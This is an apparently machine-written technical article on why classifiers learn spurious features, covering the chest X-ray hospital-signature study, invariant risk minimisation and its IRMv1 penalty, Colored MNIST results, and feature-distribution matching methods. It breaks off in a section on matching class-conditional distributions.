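# Learning features that are stable across environments compared with randomising the nuisance

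## Why do models rely on features that later stop predicting the label?

A supervised learning model learns to predict a label, such as the species of an animal, from an input, such as a photograph, using examples that contain both. It usually works well on new examples that resemble the old ones. But a feature that accompanied the label in the training data, such as the background of the photograph, may accompany it less often elsewhere, and a model that depends on this feature will then make errors that did not show up in testing. Researchers have developed two kinds of remedy. One compares data from several sources and keeps the features whose link to the label is the same in each. The other starts with a factor identified in advance as unwanted and breaks its link to the label by reweighting, simulating or editing the data.

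*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A neural network can classify most of these pictures correctly by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, with cows and penguins against grass and snow.

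Real photographs produce the same failure. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, show a commercial image recogniser that labelled a cow in an alpine pasture correctly with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. The researchers also trained a network to identify species at ten locations using images from camera traps, which stay in one place and fire when an animal passes. The network misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine others. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones, so the wider background cannot be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) cautions that a classifier may do worse on unusual backgrounds because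 it confuses similar classes, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that it was using the background.

Models built since 2018 still have this problem. Large vision-language models, which handle images and text together, sometimes report objects that are not in the picture. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces part of this error to objects and backgrounds that often occur together in the training data.

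### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write $x$ for the input, which statisticians call the covariates, $y$ for the label and $f$ for the model. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$. ERM looks for the $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

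A neural network computes $f$ in two steps. It first turns the covariates into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the picture, and then predicts the label from that list. The average above does not depend on why a feature predicts the label or how long it will keep doing so. If including the background in the representation lowers the average loss, ERM favours including it.

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes the pull exact. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ an effect of it:

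$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone leaves a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. The best linear predictor from both variables puts a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, and its error is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, adding $X_2$ cuts the error from 10 to about 0.9, so ERM relies almost entirely on the effect, $X_2$, rather than the cause, $X_1$. But those weights are right only for one value of $\sigma^2$, and only while $Y$ generates $X_2$ in the same way. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction is off by roughly a million. A predictor that uses only $X_1$ keeps a weight of 1 in all these cases.

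Models can rely on a shortcut even when they don't need it to lower their error. In many tasks, a stable feature determines the label completely, as hair colour does for the label "blond" in portraits, so a shortcut adds no information. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient-based training can still produce a model that relies on the shortcut. In the paper's experiment, one of 300 coordinates equalled the label, another agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

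Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the one that separates the classes by a given margin with the smallest weights. A shortcut feature with large values needs only a small weight, and the model can use noise in the inputs to memorise the few examples where the shortcut fails. More training data of the same kind may therefore not fix the problem quickly, even when each example contains enough information to determine the correct label.

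### Nuisances and environments

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may weaken, vanish or reverse elsewhere. Such correlations can occur in text as well as images. Puli and colleagues (2021) point out that in film reviews, a director's name goes with praise during the years when that director makes well-liked films.

A nuisance, written $z$, is a variable whose changing link to the label causes a spurious correlation, as the background does in the animal pictures. An environment, also called a domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one country or one hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do. The same backgrounds appear in both countries and vary from picture to picture, but the countries differ in how often each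 background occurs with each animal. So each environment has one particular link between the nuisance and the label.

Puli and colleagues write this down as a family of distributions, one for each environment $D$:

$$p_D(y, z, x) = p(y)\, p_D(z \mid y)\, p(x \mid z, y).$$

The factors, from left to right, describe sampling an animal, then a background given the animal, then a picture given both. Only the middle factor has the subscript $D$, so only the link between animal and background can change. This is an idealisation, because real environments also differ in how common each label is, in their cameras, and in who assigned the labels.

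### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a medical example, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. The share of X-rays with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

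The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai together reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Within each home system, however, it reached only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Much of the pooled score evidently came from telling the systems apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled X-rays.

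The researchers trained a second network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of X-rays from NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have done so. Zech and colleagues tested this more directly with a controlled experiment. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied the pneumonia rate at each while keeping the overall rate at 5%. The more the hospital predicted the disease, the further the AUC on these home systems exceeded the AUC in Indiana. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 at home and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 at home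 and 0.641 in Indiana.

The clearest harm was a misleading test result. The size of the drop in performance is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and its figures have wide margins of error. Despite its apparent decline, the network trained on both systems still scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756).

Each hospital is an environment because it is a source of data. Once the researchers pooled the X-rays, the hospital an image came from also became a nuisance, a property that the network could detect but whose link to pneumonia did not hold in Indiana.

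Later work confirms that the hospital signature persists, but studies differ on how much performance models lose on new data. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four public datasets an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. Their diagnostic models did much worse on other datasets, with many AUCs close to chance. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a smaller decline. The average AUC of their network, trained at NIH, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose at two hospitals in Hanoi, where panels of radiologists had supplied cleaner labels. The cut-off for raising an alarm transferred much less well, and the share of lung oedema cases that the network flagged fell from 42%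 to under 1% at Stanford. Neither study shows that the hospital signature caused the declines, because patients, labels and equipment all changed together.

### What a better predictor would achieve

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the average over the training data with a worst case. Let $R_e(f)$ be the risk of $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there. The worst-case risk, or out-of-distribution (OOD) risk, is

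$$R_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R_e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains the training environments and many others that nobody has observed.

Suppose that in the two countries above camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. A classifier that uses only the background misclassifies 20% of pictures in the first country and 10% in the second, or 15% of an equal mixture. Another classifier uses only the animal's shape and misclassifies 18% in every country. Given the equal mixture, ERM picks the background classifier because its average error is lower. In a third country, where only 10% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the background classifier misclassifies 90% of pictures, while the shape classifier still misclassifies 18%.

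This protection has a drawback, since the shape classifier makes nearly twice as many mistakes in the second country. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains. If the link will never reverse, ignoring the background loses accuracy for no benefit. If environments can differ in any way, no predictor is safe, so every method has to assume that something stays fixed.

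*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains that what stays fixed depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. In causal prediction, the input causes the label. For example, a genetic sequence determines how a cell splices it, and the splicing mechanism $p(y \mid x)$ may well be the same in a new species whose sequences look different. In anticausal prediction, the label causes the input, as when someone's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The stable mechanism is then $p(x \mid y)$, but the model needs $p(y \mid x)$, which by Bayes' rule also depends on how common each label is.

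If a shadow on the lung were ten times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without, an X-ray with the shadow would have an 84% chance of showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, but an 11% chance at NIH, where the rate is 1.2%. The chances would differ even though the disease produces the same shadow in both places. The family of Puli and colleagues is also anticausal, but the animal and background produce the picture together, so $p(x \mid y, z)$ is stable while $p(x \mid y)$ shifts whenever the background's link to the animal does.

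### Why the training data cannot settle the matter alone

In photographs from a single source, grass and horns both predict the label "cow", and nothing in the joint distribution of pictures and labels shows that one of these links may fail elsewhere. Pooling several sources does not help if the source of each example is not recorded. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give two ways of generating data that yield the same pooled distribution, although the stable feature of one is the spurious feature of the other. Yet researchers routinely discard records of where examples came from. Arjovsky and colleagues cite MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the work of different writers so that training and test data would match.

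The missing knowledge has to come from outside, and the methods compared here use two kinds. One is knowing which variable is the nuisance and what value it takes for each training example. Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD; Puli et al., 2021) uses this to imitate data in which nuisance and label are independent, and it can start from a single environment. But someone must first notice the nuisance, which can be hard. Zech and colleagues' network separated images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards without error. They discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the emergency department used a different make of scanner and stored its images with inverted colours.

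The other kind of knowledge is which environment each example came from. Researchers then don't need to identify the nuisance, provided the strength of its link to the label differs noticeably between environments, such as 80% in one and 90% in another. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this information to look for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

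Domain generalisation means learning from several labelled environments to predict well in an unseen one. It is harder than domain adaptation, in which the learner also receives unlabelled examples from the test environment. For example, a hospital makes domain adaptation possible if it provides a batch of its own X-rays, without diagnoses, before installing a classifier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that without data from the test environment, a method has to assume that some statistical regularity holds across both training and test environments, and methods differ in which regularity they assume.

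## How does invariant risk minimisation look for stable features?

IRM adapts an older statistical method, invariant causal prediction, to inputs such as images. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced that method for tables of measured variables, such as gene activity, collected under several experimental conditions. The method relies on the fact that the distribution of the target given all its direct causes stays the same when an experimenter disturbs any variables other than the target. The distribution given a different set of variables, such as effects of the target or only some of its causes, will often change.

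The method tests every subset of the variables to see whether a single linear regression of the target on that subset, with the same coefficients and noise distribution, fits every environment. A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals, the errors left over, have the same mean and variance in every environment. The method returns the variables that belong to every subset that passes. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more after knockouts of other genes than without them, so the empty subset failed. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, and the subset containing only that gene passed.

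If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every variable this procedure outputs belongs to the true invariant set. This holds because the true set is one of the subsets tested, and whenever it passes its own test, the intersection of the passing subsets cannot contain anything outside it. But the procedure is cautious. With a single environment, for example, the empty subset passes, so the output is empty.

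None of this carries over to pixels. There is no reason to think that any pixel causes the label. The causal relations hold between things in the world, such as an animal and its surroundings, each of which affects many pixels at once. There are also too many subsets to search, since even a small MNIST digit has 784 pixels and therefore more than $10^{235}$ subsets. The number of subsets is a problem even for ordinary variables. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty subset has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, even when the relations are linear and the covariances are known exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can be both fast and reliable on every problem of this kind.

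### Two environments, three regressions

The earlier example of a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ shows what IRM is meant to find. Arjovsky and colleagues give $X_1$ the same variance, $\sigma^2$, as the noise in $Y$, and use two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. To regress $Y$ on both variables, one solves the normal equations, which set the derivative of the squared error to zero:

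$$\sigma^2\alpha_1 + \sigma^2\alpha_2 = \sigma^2, \qquad \sigma^2\alpha_1 + (2\sigma^2+1)\,\alpha_2 = 2\sigma^2.$$

Their solution is the pair of weights given earlier, $\alpha_1 = 1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\alpha_2 = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. The regressions on one variable are simpler still.

| Regression of $Y$ on | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
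| $X_2$ alone | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ keeps the same coefficient across environments. The coefficients in the other rows change slightly, and a researcher who saw only the errors would have no reason to worry, because the regression on both variables predicts far better in both environments.

Other methods miss the stable regression. ERM on an equal mixture of the two environments gives coefficients of 1/16 and 15/16, as if $\sigma^2$ were 15. Minimising the worst error over the training environments also fails. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the same errors, and the coefficient on $X_2$ stays between 10/11 and 20/21 whatever the weights. Invariant causal prediction fails because it requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment. Here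 the variance doubles, so with enough data the method rejects all four subsets of the features, including the correct one.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement. They count any intervention as a possible environment if it leaves the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged and keeps the noise variance within a finite range. A predictor that is invariant across all of these environments uses only the direct causes of $Y$ and has the lowest worst-case risk.

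### The constrained problem

Write $\Phi$ for the representation and $w$ for the classifier that turns it into a prediction (the name "classifier" is customary even when $Y$ is a number). IRM looks for the pair with the smallest total training error,

$$\sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi),$$

where $e$ runs over the set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ of training environments. But the pair also has to meet a constraint in each of these environments:

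$$R_e(w \circ \Phi) \le R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every other classifier } w'.$$

The constraint admits only those pairs in which $w$ is the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment taken separately.

In the example, a $\Phi$ that keeps only $X_1$ meets the constraint with $w = 1$. A $\Phi$ that keeps both variables violates the constraint because the best weights differ between the environments. A $\Phi$ that outputs zero for every input meets the constraint trivially, and only the error term rules it out.

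For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best classifier predicts the average label given the representation. The constraint then requires this average, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$, to be the same in every environment for each value $h$ that occurs in all of them. With cross-entropy and no restriction on $w$, this means that once $\Phi(X)$ is known, the environment carries no further information about the label. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) expresses this as conditional independence. In the two countries with 80% and 90% of animals on their usual ground, and equal numbers of cows and camels, a picture with grass shows a cow with probability 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. The best guess is "cow" in both, but the best probability differs, so a representation that consists of the background violates the constraint.

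The constraints are difficult to enforce because each is itself an optimisation problem. Checking whether a given $\Phi$ is admissible requires training the best classifier on top of it in every environment. Each step of training a neural network changes $\Phi$, so all these classifiers would have to be trained again.

### From the constraint to a penalty

IRMv1 is the practical version, and Arjovsky and colleagues reach it in a few moves. They first replace the constraint by a penalty $D(w, \Phi, e)$ that measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$:

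$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \big[ R_e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \big].$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much a violation costs.

For a linear classifier and squared error, the normal equations give the best $w$ in each environment directly:

$$w_e = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\big].$$

The squared distance between $w$ and $w_e$ behaves badly as a penalty. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the effect gets through, and let $w = (1, 0)$. We want $c = 0$. But when $c$ is tiny and non-zero, the best classifier compensates by giving $cX_2$ a weight of $10/(11c)$. This makes the penalty very large near $c = 0$ and smaller as $c$ grows, so gradient descent would move away from the representation we want.

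Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse, and what remains is a measure of how badly $w$ violates the normal equations:

$$D_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\big] \big\|^2.$$

In the example this equals $\sigma^4c^2$, which is $100c^2$ in the first environment and $400c^2$ in the second. It is smooth and is zero only at $c = 0$.

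Training could still make the penalty vanish without making the predictor any more invariant. Multiplying $\Phi$ by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by $\gamma$ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^2$. Fixing $w$ prevents this without loss of generality, because $\Phi$ can absorb any change in $w$. One permissible choice is $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and then only the first component of $\Phi$ affects the prediction. So $\Phi$ may as well output a single number, the prediction itself, with $w$ fixed at 1.0.

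It seems odd that a constant could test for anything. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that nothing is lost. If $v$ is the vector of weights on the inputs, some representation and some shared optimal classifier produce $v$ exactly when

$$v^\top \nabla R_e(v) = 0 \quad \text{in every environment.}$$

In words, multiplying all the predictions by a common factor close to 1 does not lower the error anywhere, to first order. Applied to a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the example, the condition becomes

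$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0.$$

With one environment, an ellipse of pairs $(a, b)$ satisfies this, including the ERM solution. With two values of $\sigma^2$, both the bracket and $b$ must be zero, which leaves $a = 0$ (the null predictor) or $a = 1$ (the causal predictor). Minimising the error term then selects the causal predictor, since its error is half as large.

For squared error, the violation of the normal equations at $w = 1.0$ is, up to a constant factor, the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. That derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the final form:

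$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The first term rewards accuracy. The second is the squared slope of the risk in environment $e$ as the predictions are scaled up or down from their current size. If the slope is positive, smaller predictions would do better in that environment, and if it is negative, larger ones would. The pooled ERM solution, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, has a slope of about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles on this solution, but their squares do not cancel. In classification, $w$ multiplies the scores that determine the predicted probabilities. A model that uses only the background and is trained on an equal mixture of the two countries will be 85% confident, which is too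 high for one country and too low for the other.

The penalty can be weak near the solution, so $\lambda$ has to be large. In the two-variable example, $\lambda = 100{,}000$ still leaves a weight of about 0.05 on $X_2$. The short program that Arjovsky and colleagues published with the method multiplies the error by 0.00001 but not the penalty, which is equivalent to using the same $\lambda$. The program also estimates the squared slope by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches of examples, because squaring the slope from one batch would add that batch's sampling noise to the penalty.

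IRMv1 is still the most widely used version of invariant risk minimisation, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies it to text classifiers. Norman and Meir (2025) list several later substitutes for it in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*.

The last step weakens the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a classifier can be the best linear one in every environment without being the best of any kind, and they leave open whether this matters in practice. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that every predictor that satisfies the full constraint also passes the scalar test, but some predictors pass the test without satisfying the constraint. A later section covers the harm these predictors can do.

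### What the linear theorem guarantees

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it extends to environments nobody has seen. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does under linear assumptions, in what they number Theorem 9. Suppose that

$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e),$$

where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. The hidden variables $Z_1$ are the stable ones. The others, $Z_2$, may correlate with $Z_1$ and with the noise in any way, and differently in each environment. Nobody observes either group directly. The learner sees $X$, a vector of $d$ numbers in which a fixed matrix $S$ has mixed the two, though in such a way that some linear map could recover $Z_1$. Unlike invariant causal prediction, the theorem therefore does not need the causes to be among the measured variables.

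Let $\Phi$ be a matrix of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent directions of the input. The theorem says that if $\Phi$ yields an invariant predictor across the training environments, it does so across all environments, provided that there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and that they lie in "linear general position". Formally, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]$, one for each environment, must span more than $d - r$ dimensions.

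The proof explains the condition. Suppose that $\Phi$ satisfied invariance in training but gave a predictor other than the stable one. Then $\Phi$ would have to send one such vector from each environment to zero. Together these vectors span more than $d - r$ dimensions, but a matrix of rank $r$ can send only $d - r$ dimensions to zero, so no such $\Phi$ exists. Each sufficiently different environment thus rules out one way for $\Phi$ to be wrong. Two random halves of the same dataset would not count as two environments, because they contribute the same vector twice. If the covariances vary freely across environments, however, a large enough collection fails the condition only by coincidence.

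With 10 input variables and a representation of rank 5, the formula gives 10 − 5 + 2 = 7, so the theorem requires at least 8 environments. With rank 2, it requires 14. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and a representation of rank 10, it requires 853. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-variable example, the theorem requires four environments, but the algebra above needed only two.

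Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic for this reason, and their simulations support that view. They used ten causal and ten non-causal variables with three training environments, and in some versions they mixed the variables or added a hidden common cause. In all eight versions, IRM came closer to the true weights than ERM or invariant causal prediction did, and it was usually orders of magnitude closer than ERM. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most variables, including real causes.

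Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, raise a more serious objection than the one about the number of environments. The theorem takes the rank $r$ as given, but the IRM objective does not determine the rank of its solution. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the objective but does not guarantee how its solution will perform. It also does not cover the case of too few environments, which Rosenfeld and colleagues went on to analyse.

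There was no theorem for neural networks at first. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each new environment removes a degree of freedom there too, but report that they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it usually holds. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, later proved that a solution of the exact constrained problem minimises the worst-case risk in a general nonlinear setting. Among other conditions, their proof assumes that every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments. Theorem 9 proves this in the linear case, but Toyota and Fukumizu say that it is still unknown what conditions would ensure it in their setting. Their proof also does not cover IRMv1.

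### Colored MNIST

With no theorem for the nonlinear case, the case for IRM on images rested on an experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a task in which a network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They first flipped each label with probability 0.25, so that a network that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green to match the noisy label, except for a random fraction of images that got the other colour. The fraction was 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

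In training, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, agreeing with it in 85% of images on average, but in the test it agrees in only 10%. The design needs label noise because without it the digit would determine the label, and colour would add no information. The digit predicts the label equally well in all three environments. IRM can identify colour as the unstable feature only because colour's agreement with the label differs by ten percentage points between the two training environments.

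| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The figures for the trained models are averages over ten runs. ERM relied on colour and did far worse than guessing once the colours were reversed. IRM's accuracy was nearly 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test. Its test accuracy was still about six points below that of a network trained without colour, and it varied more between runs. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the frequency of each label against the IRM network's output, the curves for the three environments lay close together except at the extremes. They suspect there were too few examples there to detect small differences.

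Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, so that they can write down the exact solutions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ERM predictor outputs 0.89 when digit and colour both indicate the positive class and −0.31 when only the digit does, so the colour determines the predicted class. The IRM predictor outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to the digit alone, and for these environments the scalar version finds the same predictor. They note that the task falls outside Theorem 9, because flipping a label at random is not the same as adding independent noise to it. The success on Colored MNIST is therefore evidence about this task and does not confirm the theorem.

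The result also required careful tuning. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) reports that the original experiment imposed the large penalty only after 190 training steps, which let the network learn something first. *DivIL* (2025) lists the full settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,257.

Such a search needs a score to optimise, and accuracy in the training environments is a poor choice because it rewards reliance on colour. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its own experiments on Colored MNIST, like earlier ones, chose the range of settings by looking at performance in the test environment, and calls this hard to avoid on this task. In true domain generalisation, test performance is not available when choosing settings. The 66.9% is therefore better read as the accuracy IRMv1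 can reach with good settings, which a user with only the two training environments should not expect to match.

Lopez-Paz, who helped to devise IRM, wrote in December 2026 that the evidence that it outperforms ERM had been limited. He attributed this partly to the difficulty of the optimisation, which forced researchers to use approximations such as IRMv1. He also argued that a label supplies only a few bits of information per example, too little to determine which of many possible mechanisms produced it.

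## What other kinds of invariance do domain generalisation methods enforce?

IRM requires the relation between the representation and the label to be the same in every environment. Other methods hold something else constant, such as how often each value of the representation occurs or how large the error is. Most of them add a penalty to the training error, as IRMv1 does. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) sorts them by whether the penalty compares features, predictors or gradients.

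The two countries with cows and camels show why the choice matters. Here the representation $r = \Phi(x)$ is the class that a classifier outputs. Half the animals in each country are cows, and the shape classifier misclassifies 18% of the cows and 18% of the camels.

| Quantity | Background classifier, countries 1 and 2 | Shape classifier, countries 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures classed as cows, from $p(r)$ | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
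| Share of cows classed as cows, from $p(r \mid y)$ | 80%, 90% | 82%, 82% |
| Share of "cow" outputs that are right, from $p(y \mid r)$ | 80%, 90% | 82%, 82% |
| Error rate | 20%, 10% | 18%, 18% |

Grass and sand are equally common in both countries, so a penalty on $p(r)$ is zero for both classifiers. A penalty on any of the other quantities is zero only for the shape classifier. Penalties on those other quantities give different results from one another once the environments also differ in how common each class is or how noisy the labels are.

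### The distribution of the representation

Domain-adversarial training makes $p(r)$ similar across environments by setting two parts of a network against each other. In the design of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, a feature extractor with weights $\theta_f$ computes $r$. A label predictor with weights $\theta_y$ predicts $y$ from $r$, and a domain classifier with weights $\theta_d$ predicts which environment the example came from. With $L_y$ and $L_d$ for the losses on these two predictions, the objective is

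$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\, L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d).$$

Training minimises $E$ over $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ and maximises it over $\theta_d$. The domain classifier therefore gets better at recognising environments, while the extractor removes whatever information the classifier was using. To do this with ordinary gradient descent, Ganin and colleagues put a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes $r$ forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by −1.

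They built the method for domain adaptation, where an older theorem by Ben-David and colleagues supports it. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, the test error is at most the sum of the training error, a measure of how easily a classifier can separate the training and test environments, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could reach on both. The theorem does not support the method in domain generalisation, where the learner has no test examples and can only match the training environments to each other. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues point out in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) that, without further assumptions, theory gives no reason to expect this matching to help in a new environment.

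Other methods compare $p(r)$ without a second network. CORAL compares covariances. For environments $A$ and $B$ it penalises

$$\| \mathrm{Cov}(r_A) - \mathrm{Cov}(r_B) \|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices. Kernel methods use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which looks for the function $\omega$, within a chosen class, whose average differs most between the two environments:

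$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{\omega}\big( \mathbb{E}_A[\omega(r)] - \mathbb{E}_B[\omega(r)] \big).$$

If the function class is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, whereas different distributions can have the same covariance matrix.

Comparing every pair of environments takes a lot of computation as their number grows, since 10 environments make 45 pairs. Chevalley and colleagues reduce the computation by drawing a batch from each environment, splitting each batch at a random point, pooling the first parts and the second parts, and penalising the distance between the two pools. In their simulation, the strongest penalty made it impossible to identify the environment from $r$, but left only 54% accuracy on a balanced binary label. They attribute the loss to a correlation between label and environment, but the two are independent in their equations. One input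 that did not depend on the environment would have been enough for 69% accuracy, so the penalty evidently removed more information than invariance required.

Matching $p(r)$ is harmful when the environments differ in how common each label is. If $p(r)$ is the same at two hospitals, any classifier built on $r$ flags the same share of X-rays at both. Pneumonia appears in 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33 percentage points. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general bound of this kind, which grows with the gap between the label distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that match features while minimising training error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions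 differ. These methods suit environments that look different but contain the labels in similar proportions, such as photographs and computer-generated images of the same objects.

### The distribution within each class

A natural fix is to match $p(r \mid y)$, so that cows have the same distribution of representations in both countries, and so do camels. The adversarial version trains a separate domain classifier for each class. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes a common form that adds another domain classifier to compare the environments after correcting for how common each class is.

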